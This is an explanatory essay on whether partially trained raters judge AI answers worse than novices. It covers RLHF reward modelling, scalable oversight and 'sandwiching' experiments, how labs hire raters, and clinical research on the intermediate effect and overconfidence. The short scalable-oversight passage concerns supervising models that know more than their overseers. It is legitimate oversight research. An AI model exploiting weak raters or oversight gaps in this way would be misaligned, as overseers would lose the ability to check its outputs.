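# Do partially expert raters give worse feedback than novices when supervising AI models?

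## How people rate AI output and what a partially expert rater is

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers, and use the judgments to train later versions. A rater is a person who does this, or an AI model used in their place. Some raters know nothing about the subject of an answer, and some are specialists in it. Many are partially expert, like a medical student comparing two answers about a drug dose.

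People who doubt that some training is better than none often cite research on medical education, which describes an "intermediate effect" in which people midway through training recall more of a written case than novices or experts do. But recalling a case and judging an answer are different tasks, so this effect doesn't show whether partial knowledge also makes people pick the wrong answer more often.

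### From a choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model towards the outputs that raters prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, raters rank alternative outputs. Where several raters ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They then fit a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, they adjust the main model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Raters take part only in the first step, and the reward model later scores outputs that no rater has seen.

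The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

Say A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

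The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, which is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B. The developers adjust the model to reduce this penalty. A choice of B therefore narrows the gap between the two scores, and its effect is about 2.7 times as strong as the widening caused by a choice of A, because the model gave B a lower probability.

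The formula doesn't account for which answer is correct. Suppose A gives the correct dose of a drug and B gives a wrong one, but 60 out of 100 raters choose B. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.41 above A, and the last step of RLHF then trains the main model towards the wrong dose.

A rating also carries less information than one might expect. Some early projects let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the developers still reduced each mark to a plain choice before training the reward model, so a hesitant guess counted the same as a confident verdict. The choice shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the other, and both can be wrong.

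RLHF is now one part of "post-training", which turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. When a program can check the answer, by running the code or comparing the final number, developers can reward correct answers directly, without a rater judging correctness. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. A rater's knowledge therefore matters in fewer cases, and it matters most where an answer can be right or wrong but no program can check which, as in much of medicine and law.

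### Supervising a model that knows more than the rater

RLHF works as intended only if raters can tell which answer is better, and this gets harder as models improve. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. These methods are hard to test because you can't tell whether the supervision worked if nobody knows the right answer.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed a way around this that Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier, called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who evaluate how well they did only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to make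 a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook.

Sandwiching experiments divide people into experts and non-experts. The non-experts lack "some crucial skills or knowledge", which describes a shop assistant and a third-year medical student equally well. An experiment that puts both in one group can show whether non-experts succeed on average, but not whether the student did worse than the shop assistant.

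### Novice, partially expert, expert

A novice has no training in the field of the question, a partially expert rater has some training or practice in it, and an expert has full professional competence in it. A person's level depends on the question. A cardiologist is an expert on heart failure, probably partially expert on skin disease, and a novice on tax law.

It is hard to decide which raters are partially expert, because reasonable measures of expertise can rank the same people differently. For example, a surgeon with thirty years of practice, a pharmacy technician with fifteen and a pharmacist with four might all rate answers about drug interactions. Ranking them by job title might put the surgeon first and the technician last, with the pharmacist in the middle. Ranking them by years of practice puts the technician in the middle. A written test on drug interactions might well put the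 pharmacist first and the technician last, with the surgeon in the middle.

Bowman and colleagues hired five participants for each of two tasks, all meant to be non-experts. The first task used MMLU, a set of exam questions running from high school to professional level. Working without the model, one participant got 84% right, while the others got 57%. On the second task, a reading test with a tight time limit, one participant got 89% and the others got 49%, though that gap probably has more to do with fast reading than with knowledge. Both high scorers also beat the model's best result, so the researchers left them out of the analysis. That was sensible, since the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. Still, one in five participants on each task did not fit the "non-expert" label, and the researchers found this out only because they had measured how well participants did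 without the model.

When a study finds that people in the middle do worse, it matters how the study sorted them. Third-year students may differ from first-years in age, workload or motivation as well as knowledge. Sorting by test score avoids some of this, but the test of knowledge has to be separate from the test of judgment. If researchers sort people by their scores on the same questions they use to measure judgment, the middle group cannot do worse than the bottom group, because those scores define the groups.

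### Three shapes the curve could take

Suppose raters choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, and researchers plot the share of correct choices against the raters' expertise. The curve could take at least three shapes. The numbers below are invented.

| Shape | Novice | Partially expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 60% | 72% | 88% |
| Flat after a point | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Dipping in the middle | 60% | 52% | 88% |

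If the curve rises, each step in training improves ratings, and a company only has to decide how much training to pay for. If it goes flat, a company that pays for experts gets no better ratings for the extra money. The last row shows an accuracy dip, where raters at a middle level of expertise make fewer correct judgments than raters at the level below or the level above. In that case, a company that can't afford experts would do better to hire novices than partially expert raters.

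A rater who knows nothing and guesses between two answers will be right half the time. To do reliably worse than that, a rater has to hold some belief that leads them to the wrong answer. If many raters learned the same belief, they will make a systematic error, meaning that they err in the same direction and averaging their ratings does not remove the error.

Overall accuracy can hide this. A rater who is right 80% of the time on three fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest averages 52%, which looks much like guessing, even though that rater is good on most questions and gives harmful feedback on the others. A single curve for a whole field may therefore mislead, even if the average does dip.

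### When one rating is worse than another

All of this assumes a correct answer. Ratings often concern tone, tact or politics, and there it is less clear what a worse rating would be. Coyne gives a useful way to sort the cases, by asking what role the rater's judgment plays. (The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of raters.)

In the role Coyne calls *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to look at. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. A worse rater in this role is one who departs from what the designers want, and the designers can overrule that rater without explaining why. Coyne classes OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project as extension. Its researchers screened raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75%.

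In the *evidence* role, raters tell designers something the designers don't know. This may be a fact, such as whether an answer about medication dosage is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find it offensive when a chatbot repeats the lyrics of a popular song. Coyne would choose raters for the dosage question by their knowledge and perhaps exclude those who lack it. A representative sample is enough for the song question, and those raters need no special training.

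In the last role, *authority*, raters' judgments count because the raters represent the public, somewhat like a small legislature. Coyne assigns them politically contested questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Removing raters for knowing too little would defeat the purpose of representing the public.

"Worse feedback" has a clear meaning for factual and technical correctness, where it means that the rater picks the wrong answer more often. For community standards, a group of raters can give a distorted picture, but that is a sampling problem, and more training might even make the group less typical. For taste, the only standard is what the designers want. The claim that accuracy dips with partial expertise is therefore about the factual cases. In those cases, Coyne's advice to favour raters with expertise assumes that more expertise means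 better judgment. If there is a dip, that assumption would be wrong when the choice is between novices and partially expert raters.

Real ratings rarely separate these qualities. A rater comparing two answers about a dose may prefer the one with the kinder tone, and the reward model receives a single choice that combines accuracy and tone. Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately. This would also help research on raters, because if a medical student prefers an answer with the wrong dose for its tone, that choice is not evidence of how partial medical knowledge affects ratings.

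### Who the raters are in late 2026

AI laboratories publish little about their raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a short passage on "crowd workers", whom Anthropic hires through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave). The passage does not include the workers' number or qualifications.

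The news article *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. Under the instructions, a good reply gives "helpful and accurate assistance" in a clear and suitably warm style, so contractors judge correctness and tone together. Contractors are also told to escalate tasks that involve safety concerns or personal information, which is different from passing on a question they don't know enough to judge.

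Some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox described. Mercor, a company that recruits some of them, calls its workers "experts" and says it hires them for their expertise and judgment. Among such workers, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs elsewhere and recent graduates with advanced degrees. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes an unemployed former journalist and content marketer who applied to Mercor after a message invited her to. Mercor first had her write model answers and criteria for judging them. Some days after a supervisor announced that the project had been cancelled, Mercor offered her a new job rating chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam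 practising their English. She brought the same training to both jobs but had to judge different material in each.

Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces reporting from the time of Gemini 2.5, when thousands of people rated Google's AI output through the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater had ten minutes for each task, which leaves little time to look anything up.

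Raters also differ in more than knowledge. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that one contractor admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, and that others lost their jobs for letting an AI model do the work. Researchers comparing novices with partially expert raters could easily mistake differences in effort or chatbot use for effects of training.

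AI models are also openly used as raters. Coyne describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model ranks the outputs, and Constitutional AI, in which it ranks them using principles written by people. Early studies found results about as good as those from human raters, or better, at much lower cost. An AI rater has no job title or years of practice, so the only way to place it among novices and experts is to test it.

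Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He also says that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the error rates of raters with different levels of training for a leading model. Most of the evidence about people with partial knowledge comes from other settings, the oldest of it from medical schools.

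## What clinical studies found about people midway through training

Psychologists found the intermediate effect in the 1980s by giving people a short description of a patient, taking it away, and asking them to write down everything they remembered. People midway through training remembered more than both novices and experts. This surprised the psychologists, who expected recall to increase with expertise, as it had in studies of other fields. Chess masters remember the positions of pieces better than weaker players do, and people who know a lot about baseball remember more of a report of a game than people who know little. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, still define the effect by recall alone, without mentioning diagnostic accuracy.

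### The endocarditis experiment

Schmidt and Boshuizen tried to explain the effect in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall* (1993). They tested 120 people at the University of Limburg in the Netherlands, in five groups of 24. First-year allied health sciences students served as laypeople. The other four groups were medical students in their second, fourth and sixth years of a six-year course, and internists (specialists in internal medicine) with at least two years of experience.

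Everyone read the same 270-word case. A 27-year-old unemployed man comes to an emergency room after four days of fever and shaking chills. He says a cat bit him a week earlier and that he briefly lost the sight in one eye. On examination, he has puncture wounds inside his left elbow and a heart murmur. The correct diagnosis is acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of a heart valve, which he probably got from a contaminated needle while injecting drugs. The cat bite is probably a cover story for the needle marks. The case is fairly hard even for specialists, since two of eight cardiologists in an earlier study did not diagnose it correctly.

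A third of each group had three and a half minutes to read the case, a third had one and a quarter minutes, and a third had 30 seconds. The participants did not know a memory test was coming. Afterwards they wrote down what they remembered, gave a diagnosis, and explained what was happening in the patient's body.

To score recall, the researchers split the texts into "propositions", each made of two linked ideas. "Murmur heard over the aortic valve" is one proposition, and the murmur's loudness is another. The case contained 71 propositions.

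With three and a half minutes to read, all three groups of medical students recalled significantly more propositions than the laypeople or the internists, and the internists recalled the least. With one and a quarter minutes, only the fourth- and sixth-year students still recalled more than the internists and laypeople. With 30 seconds, the sixth-year students and internists recalled about the same amount, and more than everyone else.

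The hump disappeared mainly because students recalled much less when they had less time. The internists' recall changed little, and the change was not statistically significant. (There were only eight internists at each reading time, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.)

Diagnostic accuracy rose steadily with expertise, with no peak midway through training. Participants earned two points for naming endocarditis and one point each for four further details, such as "bacterial" or the contaminated needles. In *Transitory Stages In the Development of Medical Expertise*, an earlier report of the same experiment, Schmidt, Boshuizen and Hobus (1988) describe the accuracy curve as "monotonically increasing". They add that the most experienced group made the most accurate diagnoses in all the studies they reviewed. The internists therefore diagnosed the best, even though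 they remembered the least when everyone had time to read. This experiment doesn't support citing the intermediate effect as evidence that judgment gets worse midway through training.

However, this experiment could hardly have shown medical students doing worse than laypeople, whatever mistaken beliefs the students held. Participants had to come up with the diagnosis themselves, and a layperson who has never heard of endocarditis will score about zero, the lowest possible score. Schmidt and colleagues note that the students' accuracy scores were extremely low at every reading time.

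A rater who chooses between two answers, by contrast, can do worse than a layperson who guesses. One fourth-year student in the experiment suspected drug use but still wrote that the cat had introduced the bacteria through its bite. If many students reasoned like that and had to choose between an answer that traced the infection to a needle and one that traced it to the cat, they might choose the wrong one more often than a guesser would. We can't tell from the experiment whether they would, or whether the cat would have misled laypeople just as often.

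### Why experts recall less and diagnose better

The researchers' explanation is "knowledge encapsulation", in which many detailed ideas are combined into a few broader ones that explain the same things. *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) describes how this happens over a career.

Students first learn chains of causes. In the endocarditis case, bacteria enter the blood through a needle, the body reacts with fever, the bacteria settle on a heart valve, and the damaged valve begins to leak. Small clots break away from it and travel to the eye and the kidneys. A student with this knowledge works through a new case sign by sign, looking for a cause for each. This is slow, but the student has to think about every detail and so remembers many of them.

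Once students start to see patients, they meet the same groups of signs repeatedly and begin to take shortcuts. Suppose a case describes a drug user with a high fever, shaking chills, sweating, exhaustion, shortness of breath and a fast pulse. An experienced internist reads these signs as "septic condition" and remembers that phrase, while a student might remember the six signs.

With more practice, doctors combine these broad concepts with knowledge of who tends to get a disease and under what circumstances. This forms an "illness script", a typical story of the disease that helps them decide what to check next. They still return to the detailed biology when a case doesn't match any script they know, and specialists use more of it to explain cases outside their field than cases within it. A cardiologist faced with a skin disease may therefore reason somewhat like an advanced student.

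Encapsulation directly lowers recall scores. According to Schmidt and Boshuizen, "septic condition" covers 26 of the 71 propositions in the endocarditis case. A student who lists those details one by one can score up to 26 points, while an internist who writes "septic condition" scores far fewer. In their recall, the internists used five times as many of these summaries as the sixth-year students did. Some of the hump therefore comes from how recall was scored.

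The explanations that participants wrote followed the same pattern. The fourth-year student who blamed the cat produced 42 propositions and tried to account for nearly every sign in the text, while an internist with 11 years of experience produced ten. Yet the internists' short explanations contained more of the 11 high-level ideas that the researchers considered sufficient to explain the case. A long, detailed explanation is therefore weak evidence that its writer judged the case well.

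To test whether experienced doctors had forgotten their biology, Boshuizen and Schmidt asked 20 people at different levels of expertise to think aloud about a patient with an inflamed pancreas and then explain the case. If the experienced doctors had lost the detailed knowledge, they should have struggled to supply it when explaining the case. If they still had it but no longer used it, their explanations should have had little in common with what they said while thinking aloud. The overlap was 56.2% among experts, compared with 14.9% among novices, which suggests that the experts' broad concepts were still connected to the underlying detail.

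Schmidt and Boshuizen ran a second experiment to test the cause of the hump directly. They asked 100 people, again from laypeople to internists, to say everything they knew about endocarditis, for either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes. Everyone then had 30 seconds to read the case. This reading time had removed the hump in the first experiment, but in the second the hump came back. The medical students recalled more if they had talked for longer, whereas the internists' recall stayed the same. This is good evidence that students recall so much because they have detailed biological knowledge active in their minds as they read.

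Diagnostic accuracy also rose with expertise in this experiment, but that result deserves less weight because the researchers gave everyone a strong hint about the diagnosis by asking them to talk about endocarditis just before showing them a case of it.

The hump has other possible explanations. It seems unlikely that the internists were just less willing to write long answers for a researcher, because they said more about endocarditis than the students did when asked to. But doctors write reports on patients all the time and may have learned a habit of shorthand, which is harder to rule out. Schmidt and Boshuizen take this possibility seriously. They reply in part that other researchers had found intermediate effects in tasks that involved no recall, citing Grant and Marsden (1988) and Patel, Evans and Kaufman (1988).

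### Two works cited for effects outside recall

These two citations matter, because an intermediate effect outside recall might be an effect on judgment. Neither is cited for that.

Grant and Marsden studied which items of knowledge clinicians draw on when they work on a clinical problem. Different clinicians used different items for the same problem. These differences shrank temporarily during medical school and the first year of hospital work, then grew with experience. This mid-training drop in variety doesn't show that people make more mistakes at that stage, but it could still matter for rating, because people who draw on the same taught knowledge may also make the same mistakes.

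The book chapter by Patel, Evans and Kaufman proposes a cognitive framework for how doctors and patients interact. Schmidt and colleagues cite it briefly, without saying what it measured or giving any numbers, and do not present it as evidence that accuracy falls midway through training. In the next sentence, they state that the most experienced group was the most accurate in all the studies reviewed.

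However, that remark compares the most experienced group with everyone else, so it leaves open whether people midway through training outperformed beginners in every study.

### How reliable the recall effect is

Even for recall, results before 1993 were mixed. In a 1989 study of 48 medical students and 16 family physicians, Boshuizen found that fourth- and fifth-year students recalled almost twice as much as second-years, and also more than the physicians. Hassebrock and colleagues found no difference between students, residents and heart specialists straight after reading, but a week later the specialists remembered significantly less. Two other studies found no significant differences.

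Schmidt and Boshuizen attribute those last two results to short reading times. This explanation fits their own experiment, but it fits less well with a 1983 study by Muzzin and colleagues, who gave people only 45 seconds per case and still found that students and residents recalled more than physicians. Reading time probably matters, but it can't be the only factor.

Five years later, the original researchers failed to reproduce their own result. In *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall*, van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1998) repeated most of the 1993 procedure with medical students and internists, but used four cases instead of one. Recall rose in a straight line with expertise. The result differed because the internists recalled much more than those in 1993. Their recall also fell as much as the students' did when reading time was short, whereas the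 1993 internists had seemed almost unaffected by time pressure. Diagnostic accuracy rose with expertise, as before.

van de Wiel and colleagues could not say why the internists had behaved differently. They concluded that experts can represent a case either in detail or in compact form. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a theory that allows experts to do either can accommodate high recall as easily as low recall.

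A later experiment gives some idea of what makes experts switch. In *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case Recall through the Manipulation of Processing*, Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005) gave six cases to kidney specialists, students midway through training and novices. Some cases contained only laboratory results. Others contained the same kind of information, but participants had to elaborate on each result. The rest also included the patient's history and physical examination.

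Recall rose with expertise when participants had to elaborate, but when they saw the results as part of a patient's story, the students recalled more than either the novices or the specialists. The instruction to elaborate changed only the specialists' recall. It seems specialists can recall the details when made to attend to each one, but don't normally bother.

Wimmers and colleagues conclude that recall rises with expertise only when something disrupts the normal way of reading a case. I find this hard to reconcile with the 1998 experiment, in which the researchers kept most of the original procedure and experts still recalled the most.

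If changing the instructions can reverse the relationship between expertise and recall, the number of details people recall is a poor measure of how good they are at the job.

### The radiologists who got worse

The best clinical evidence for a real dip in accuracy comes from X-ray reading. In the 1980s, Alan Lesgold's group at the University of Pittsburgh compared radiologists at different stages of their careers. Lesgold, Gabrys and Magone look back on that work in their 1990 report to the US Office of Naval Research, *Cognitive and Instructional Theories of Impasses in Learning*.

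The group compared junior residents with less than two years of specialist training, senior residents with more than two, and staff radiologists at least five years past residency. The senior residents diagnosed films less accurately than either the juniors or the staff.

By chance, several people who had taken part in one study as junior residents took part in a later one as senior residents and saw the same films again. In several cases, they misdiagnosed a film they had diagnosed correctly the first time. Because this compares the same people at two stages of training, a difference in talent between one year's intake and the next can't explain these errors.

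The apparent setback could still be partly luck. A resident who guesses right on a hard film may well miss it the next time without having become any worse. To tell a setback from chance, we would need to know how many diagnoses changed from wrong to right over the same period, and the 1990 report doesn't give that number.

Lesgold and colleagues also acknowledge that the groups were small, although the effects were consistent, and that the studies included "no real novices". Even the junior residents were qualified doctors with some training in radiology, so both groups of residents were partially expert, in the sense used for raters. The dip therefore lies between two levels of partial expertise, and the studies don't show whether senior residents would do worse than people with no medical training.

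The group then ran 19 laboratory experiments to try to produce such setbacks and study their causes, but could not produce them reliably.

In the first experiments, people searched for drawings of military planes hidden among random lines. Twenty people took the easier version and improved steadily from 55% to 92% correct. A harder task with hidden animals looked more promising, because participants stayed at around 10% correct, where chance was 5%. But a member of the research team who was new to the task practised it for 20 sessions and was close to perfect by about the seventh. Another group of participants scored 23% on the same task, and the researchers began to suspect that the earlier participants had lacked motivation.

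The closest result to a drop in performance came from a task in which 15 people diagnosed faults in a digital number display. Those who began with a simplified version scored about 11 percentage points lower when they moved to the full version, while those who did the full version twice gained 3 points. The full version was harder, with more kinds of fault and sometimes two faulty segments at once, so the drop doesn't show that simplified training made anyone worse.

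The last experiments used artificial pictures of speech sounds. Nine out of ten people learned to tell "b" from "p", but only two learned to tell "d" from "g", because the clue to that difference is in the part of the picture that shows the neighbouring vowel. The others were stuck, but they had not lost an ability they once had. A later version of the experiment with a changed task did not reproduce the pattern.

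These failures count somewhat against the radiology result, since researchers don't understand an effect they can't produce on purpose. But participants spent hours on the laboratory tasks, while residents spend years learning to read films. Lesgold and colleagues themselves concluded that it would be better to study people at different points in real training, as the radiology studies had done. The most useful check would be to repeat the radiology comparison with more residents and add a group of true novices, which none of the 19 experiments did.

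The result may not extend to comparing written answers. The group expected learners to get stuck mainly on complex displays whose visible parts don't match the things they represent, such as sonar images and heart traces. A medical student comparing two written answers about a drug dose has a rather different task. The student may still choose wrongly because of a false belief about the dose, but that would be a different source of error, which the radiology studies don't test.

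### The "apprentice effect" in first-year students

A more recent study seems to show a dip much earlier in training. Smith, Hill and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum*, interviewed ten people at each of five levels, from premedical students to experienced faculty. They asked about heart failure, emphysema and pneumonia, and counted the "if–then" assertions in each answer, such as that heart failure causes swollen legs. They also mapped how each group's ideas were connected, and asked whether people could remember anyone with each disease.

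| Group | Assertions per disease | Connections in the group's map | Personal memories of a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premedical students | 4.2 | 30 | 20 |
| First-year medical students | 2.3 | 25 | 4 |
| Third-year medical students | 8.4 | 34 | 20 |
| Second-year residents | 12.4 | 56 | 21 |
| Experienced faculty | 9.6 | 35 | 18 |

First-year students scored lowest on all three measures, below people who had not yet started medical school. Smith and colleagues call this the "apprentice effect" and attribute it to anxiety and a distrust of personal experience. Premedical students readily cited the television drama *House* as a source of medical knowledge, while first-years mentioned only lectures and reading, and several hoped a laboratory test would settle the matter. First-years were also the only group whose expressions and body language were, on average, slightly negative.

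The study did not measure accuracy, because participants did not have to make a diagnosis. The interviewer named the disease and asked how they would figure out that it was causing someone's shortness of breath. A first-year student who says little may have become more careful about what counts as knowledge, and a premedical student who says more because of a television programme isn't necessarily a better judge.

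The setting may have contributed too. Some of the residents and faculty knew some of the researchers, while others may have felt they were being tested by strangers. That would make students more guarded, though it doesn't explain why first-years said less than premedical students. The participants came largely from one training system, with two years of basic science before clinical work, and Smith and colleagues suggest that this kind of course may strengthen the effect.

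The residents in the table produced the most assertions and connections, and faculty produced fewer. These interviews show the same peak midway through training as the recall studies. The pattern fits the idea that experienced doctors condense what they know, but like the recall results, it concerns how much people say.

### Which version of the claim holds up

When researchers studying the intermediate effect also scored diagnoses, accuracy rose with expertise. The effect appears or disappears depending on the reading time and the instructions, and it doesn't imply the popular claim that people midway through medical training judge worse than both beginners and experts.

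The radiology studies give some support to a narrower claim, that people who are already partly trained can get worse at a task for a while as they learn more. However, the groups were small, and the effect has not been successfully reproduced in the laboratory. The studies would give a company some reason to test senior trainees before assuming that they rate better than junior ones. Because they included no laypeople, they don't support replacing medical students with laypeople.

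None of these clinical studies compared laypeople with partially trained people on choosing between a right and a wrong answer, which is the most important comparison for someone hiring raters. The endocarditis experiments came closest, but participants had to produce a diagnosis from scratch. Laypeople scored near zero on that task, so partially trained people could hardly have scored lower.

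## The case that partial knowledge makes raters worse

The argument that partial knowledge makes raters worse starts from what people do with a question that is beyond them, and it doesn't depend on the intermediate effect. A novice comparing two answers about a heart drug has to guess or, if the task allows it, skip the question. A medical student has learned that beta blockers, which slow the heart and weaken its beat, can be dangerous for a patient whose heart failure has suddenly worsened. If the question is about a patient with stable, long-standing heart failure, the student may reject the answer that recommends a beta blocker, although it is a standard treatment for many such patients. A cardiologist would know that the rule has this limit. A novice who guesses picks the wrong answer half the time, but a student who trusts the rule picks it every time and feels sure about it.

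A question like this is a misleading item, meaning one on which a commonly taught rule gives the wrong answer. The argument claims that half-learned rules lead people to wrong answers and that people who follow these rules don't notice. Much of the evidence usually cited for it concerns only the second claim, which is about confidence rather than accuracy.

### Five ways that learning can lower performance

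Children sometimes get worse at a skill before they get better. A child who has been saying "went" for months learns that the past tense ends in "-ed" and starts saying "goed". In a 1982 book chapter, Strauss and Stavy listed five ways such setbacks can happen. Lesgold and colleagues summarise the list in their 1990 report because they had seen senior radiology residents do worse than junior ones. The rating examples here are invented.

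1. People move from a crude method they have practised to a better one they haven't. A rater who used to prefer whichever answer cited the larger medical trial takes a statistics course, and starts to weigh how each trial chose its patients and dealt with dropouts. The new method is better, but the rater makes slips in it that the old one left no room for.
2. People mix two ways of thinking about a problem without fitting them together. A bookkeeping student checks two answers about a shop's yearly profit, counting sales when the shop sends the bill but costs only when it pays them. Either convention works if the student applies it to both sides.
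3. People apply a newly learned rule to a situation that looks similar but where the rule is wrong. The student who rejects the beta blocker does this.
4. People have a rule for each of two factors but no rule for combining them. A pharmacy student knows that heavier patients need more of a certain drug and that patients with weak kidneys need less. The two answers concern a heavy patient with weak kidneys, and the student can't tell which factor matters more.
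5. People learn a general method before they can adapt it to the subject. A law student who has learned to check an answer's sources prefers the one that quotes a real judgment accurately. A practising lawyer would know that a higher court has since overturned that judgment.

All five describe people doing worse than they did before, which is easier than doing worse than a novice who guesses. The pharmacy student is in effect guessing too. The beta-blocker rule and the overturned judgment are more dangerous because they consistently lead to the wrong answer.

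Strauss and Stavy list possibilities without estimating how common each one is. Lesgold and colleagues thought people's trouble with complex displays was of a slightly different kind, but they mention unpublished experiments of their own that bear on the value of partial knowledge. They trained people over hundreds of trials to "diagnose" artificial chest X-rays, and taught some of them how the chest works and how it produces the picture. Those people took at least as long to learn as the others and did no better when the "diseases" changed.

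### Experiments in which knowledge lowered accuracy

An experiment on baseball shows how the same knowledge can help on one question and hurt on another. In *A demonstration of the costs and benefits of expertise in recognition memory*, Arkes and Freedman (1984) gave students four short baseball stories and later asked whether particular sentences had appeared in them. They compared the 16 students who scored highest on a 45-question baseball quiz (average 37) with the 16 who scored lowest (average 3).

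The knowledgeable students remembered ordinary sentences better, but they did worse when the false sentence was something a baseball fan would infer. In one story, the fielding team tried to get two players out at once, and a runner scored anyway. A fan can work out that the batter reached first base safely, and the knowledgeable students were more inclined to "remember" reading this, though it wasn't in the story. In another story, a new pitcher came in to face a left-handed hitter. Fans know that managers usually send in a left-handed pitcher for this, so the knowledgeable students were better at rejecting a sentence that called the new pitcher right-handed.

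The argument predicts this pattern, in which knowledge helps on most items and hurts on those where it suggests the wrong answer. However, the students had to remember exact wording. The batter really was safe, and a rater judging an answer about the game would be right to infer that. The experiment is good evidence that people fill gaps with what they know, but weak evidence that this makes them worse at judging what is true.

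Training in lie detection gives a clearer case of worse judgment. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an earlier experiment in which suspects, some of them lying, were taped denying that they had committed a mock crime. Forty observers judged who was lying, some after training in the Reid technique, an interrogation method that includes supposed signs of lying in speech and body language. Observers in general could not tell liars from truthful suspects. The trained ones were less accurate than the untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgments. In a follow-up, experienced detectives were no more accurate than students, but they were more confident and more likely to call a truthful suspect a liar.

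In this two-way judgment, people with some training did worse than people with none. But the detectives' years of experience didn't make them better than students, so this isn't an accuracy dip, which requires people with more expertise to judge well. More likely, the signs taught in training are poor. A company could cause the same problem by telling its raters that answers with more citations are more accurate. Medical students are in a different position, because most of what medical schools teach is right.

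The most direct test of a dip comes from *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026), in which 86 American undergraduates diagnosed hypothetical patients with diseases such as measles, mumps and meningitis. The students saw each patient's symptoms in three stages, and at each stage they chose one of four diagnoses and rated their confidence. One group got no help, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third kept the sheet throughout.

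The students who had studied the sheet for five minutes were about 9 percentage points less accurate than either other group. In a second round, the groups diagnosed new patients and could stop before seeing all the symptoms. Their accuracy did not differ significantly.

The first result should be treated with caution for several reasons. The students who kept the sheet were no more accurate than those who never had it, so the sheet can't have contained much useful information. Five minutes of reading gives someone very little expertise, and students looking things up are a poor stand-in for experts. The group without the sheet weren't complete novices either, because they knew something about colds and flu from ordinary life. The statistical test also seems to treat each student's scores at the three stages almost as if they came from three different people, which would make the 9-point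 gap look more certain than it is.

The results on confidence were more consistent. Hong and colleagues measured overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence, and the five-minute group was the most overconfident in both rounds. In the first round, it was 16 points more overconfident than the group without the sheet, but 9 of those points came from lower accuracy and only about 7 from higher confidence. In the second round, the gap was 12 points, probably mostly from higher confidence, because accuracy hardly differed.

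After the first symptoms, the five-minute group also asked for further information less often (42% of the time, compared with 60% in both other groups). This difference may matter more for rating than the confidence scores do, because a rater who feels sure has no reason to look anything up.

### Confidence that grows faster than knowledge

In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), Sanchez and Dunning studied how confidence changes as people learn. In four of their six studies, participants learned a task from experience, such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. The diseases were invented, so everyone began as a novice. According to *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple*, an article Dunning co-wrote that Hot Air reposted in 2022, participants used helpful but imperfect symptoms to decide whether each patient was healthy or sick, and found out after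 every case whether they were right.

Participants started out cautious. After a handful of correct diagnoses, their confidence jumped well above their accuracy, which Sanchez and Dunning call a "beginner's bubble". They attribute this to error-filled theories that participants built from very few cases. Participants had to revise these theories as they saw more cases, so their confidence levelled off for a while before rising again.

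The other two studies found a similar pattern in people's knowledge of personal finance. People's ratings of their own knowledge rose steeply with age among young adults, stayed level until late adulthood, and then rose again. Actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily throughout.

Participants' diagnoses kept improving even while their confidence grew faster than their accuracy, so an overconfident participant was still a better judge than a complete beginner. Overconfidence alone may not affect the training data, because developers in some projects kept only each rater's choice and discarded how strongly the rater preferred it. Confidence matters when raters can act on their doubts by skipping a question, checking a source or asking someone.

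The zombie-disease studies may also understate the problem for raters. Participants learned the right answer after every case and revised their theories as a result. Raters often get no such correction when they judge questions that no program can check, so they might keep a bad theory for much longer.

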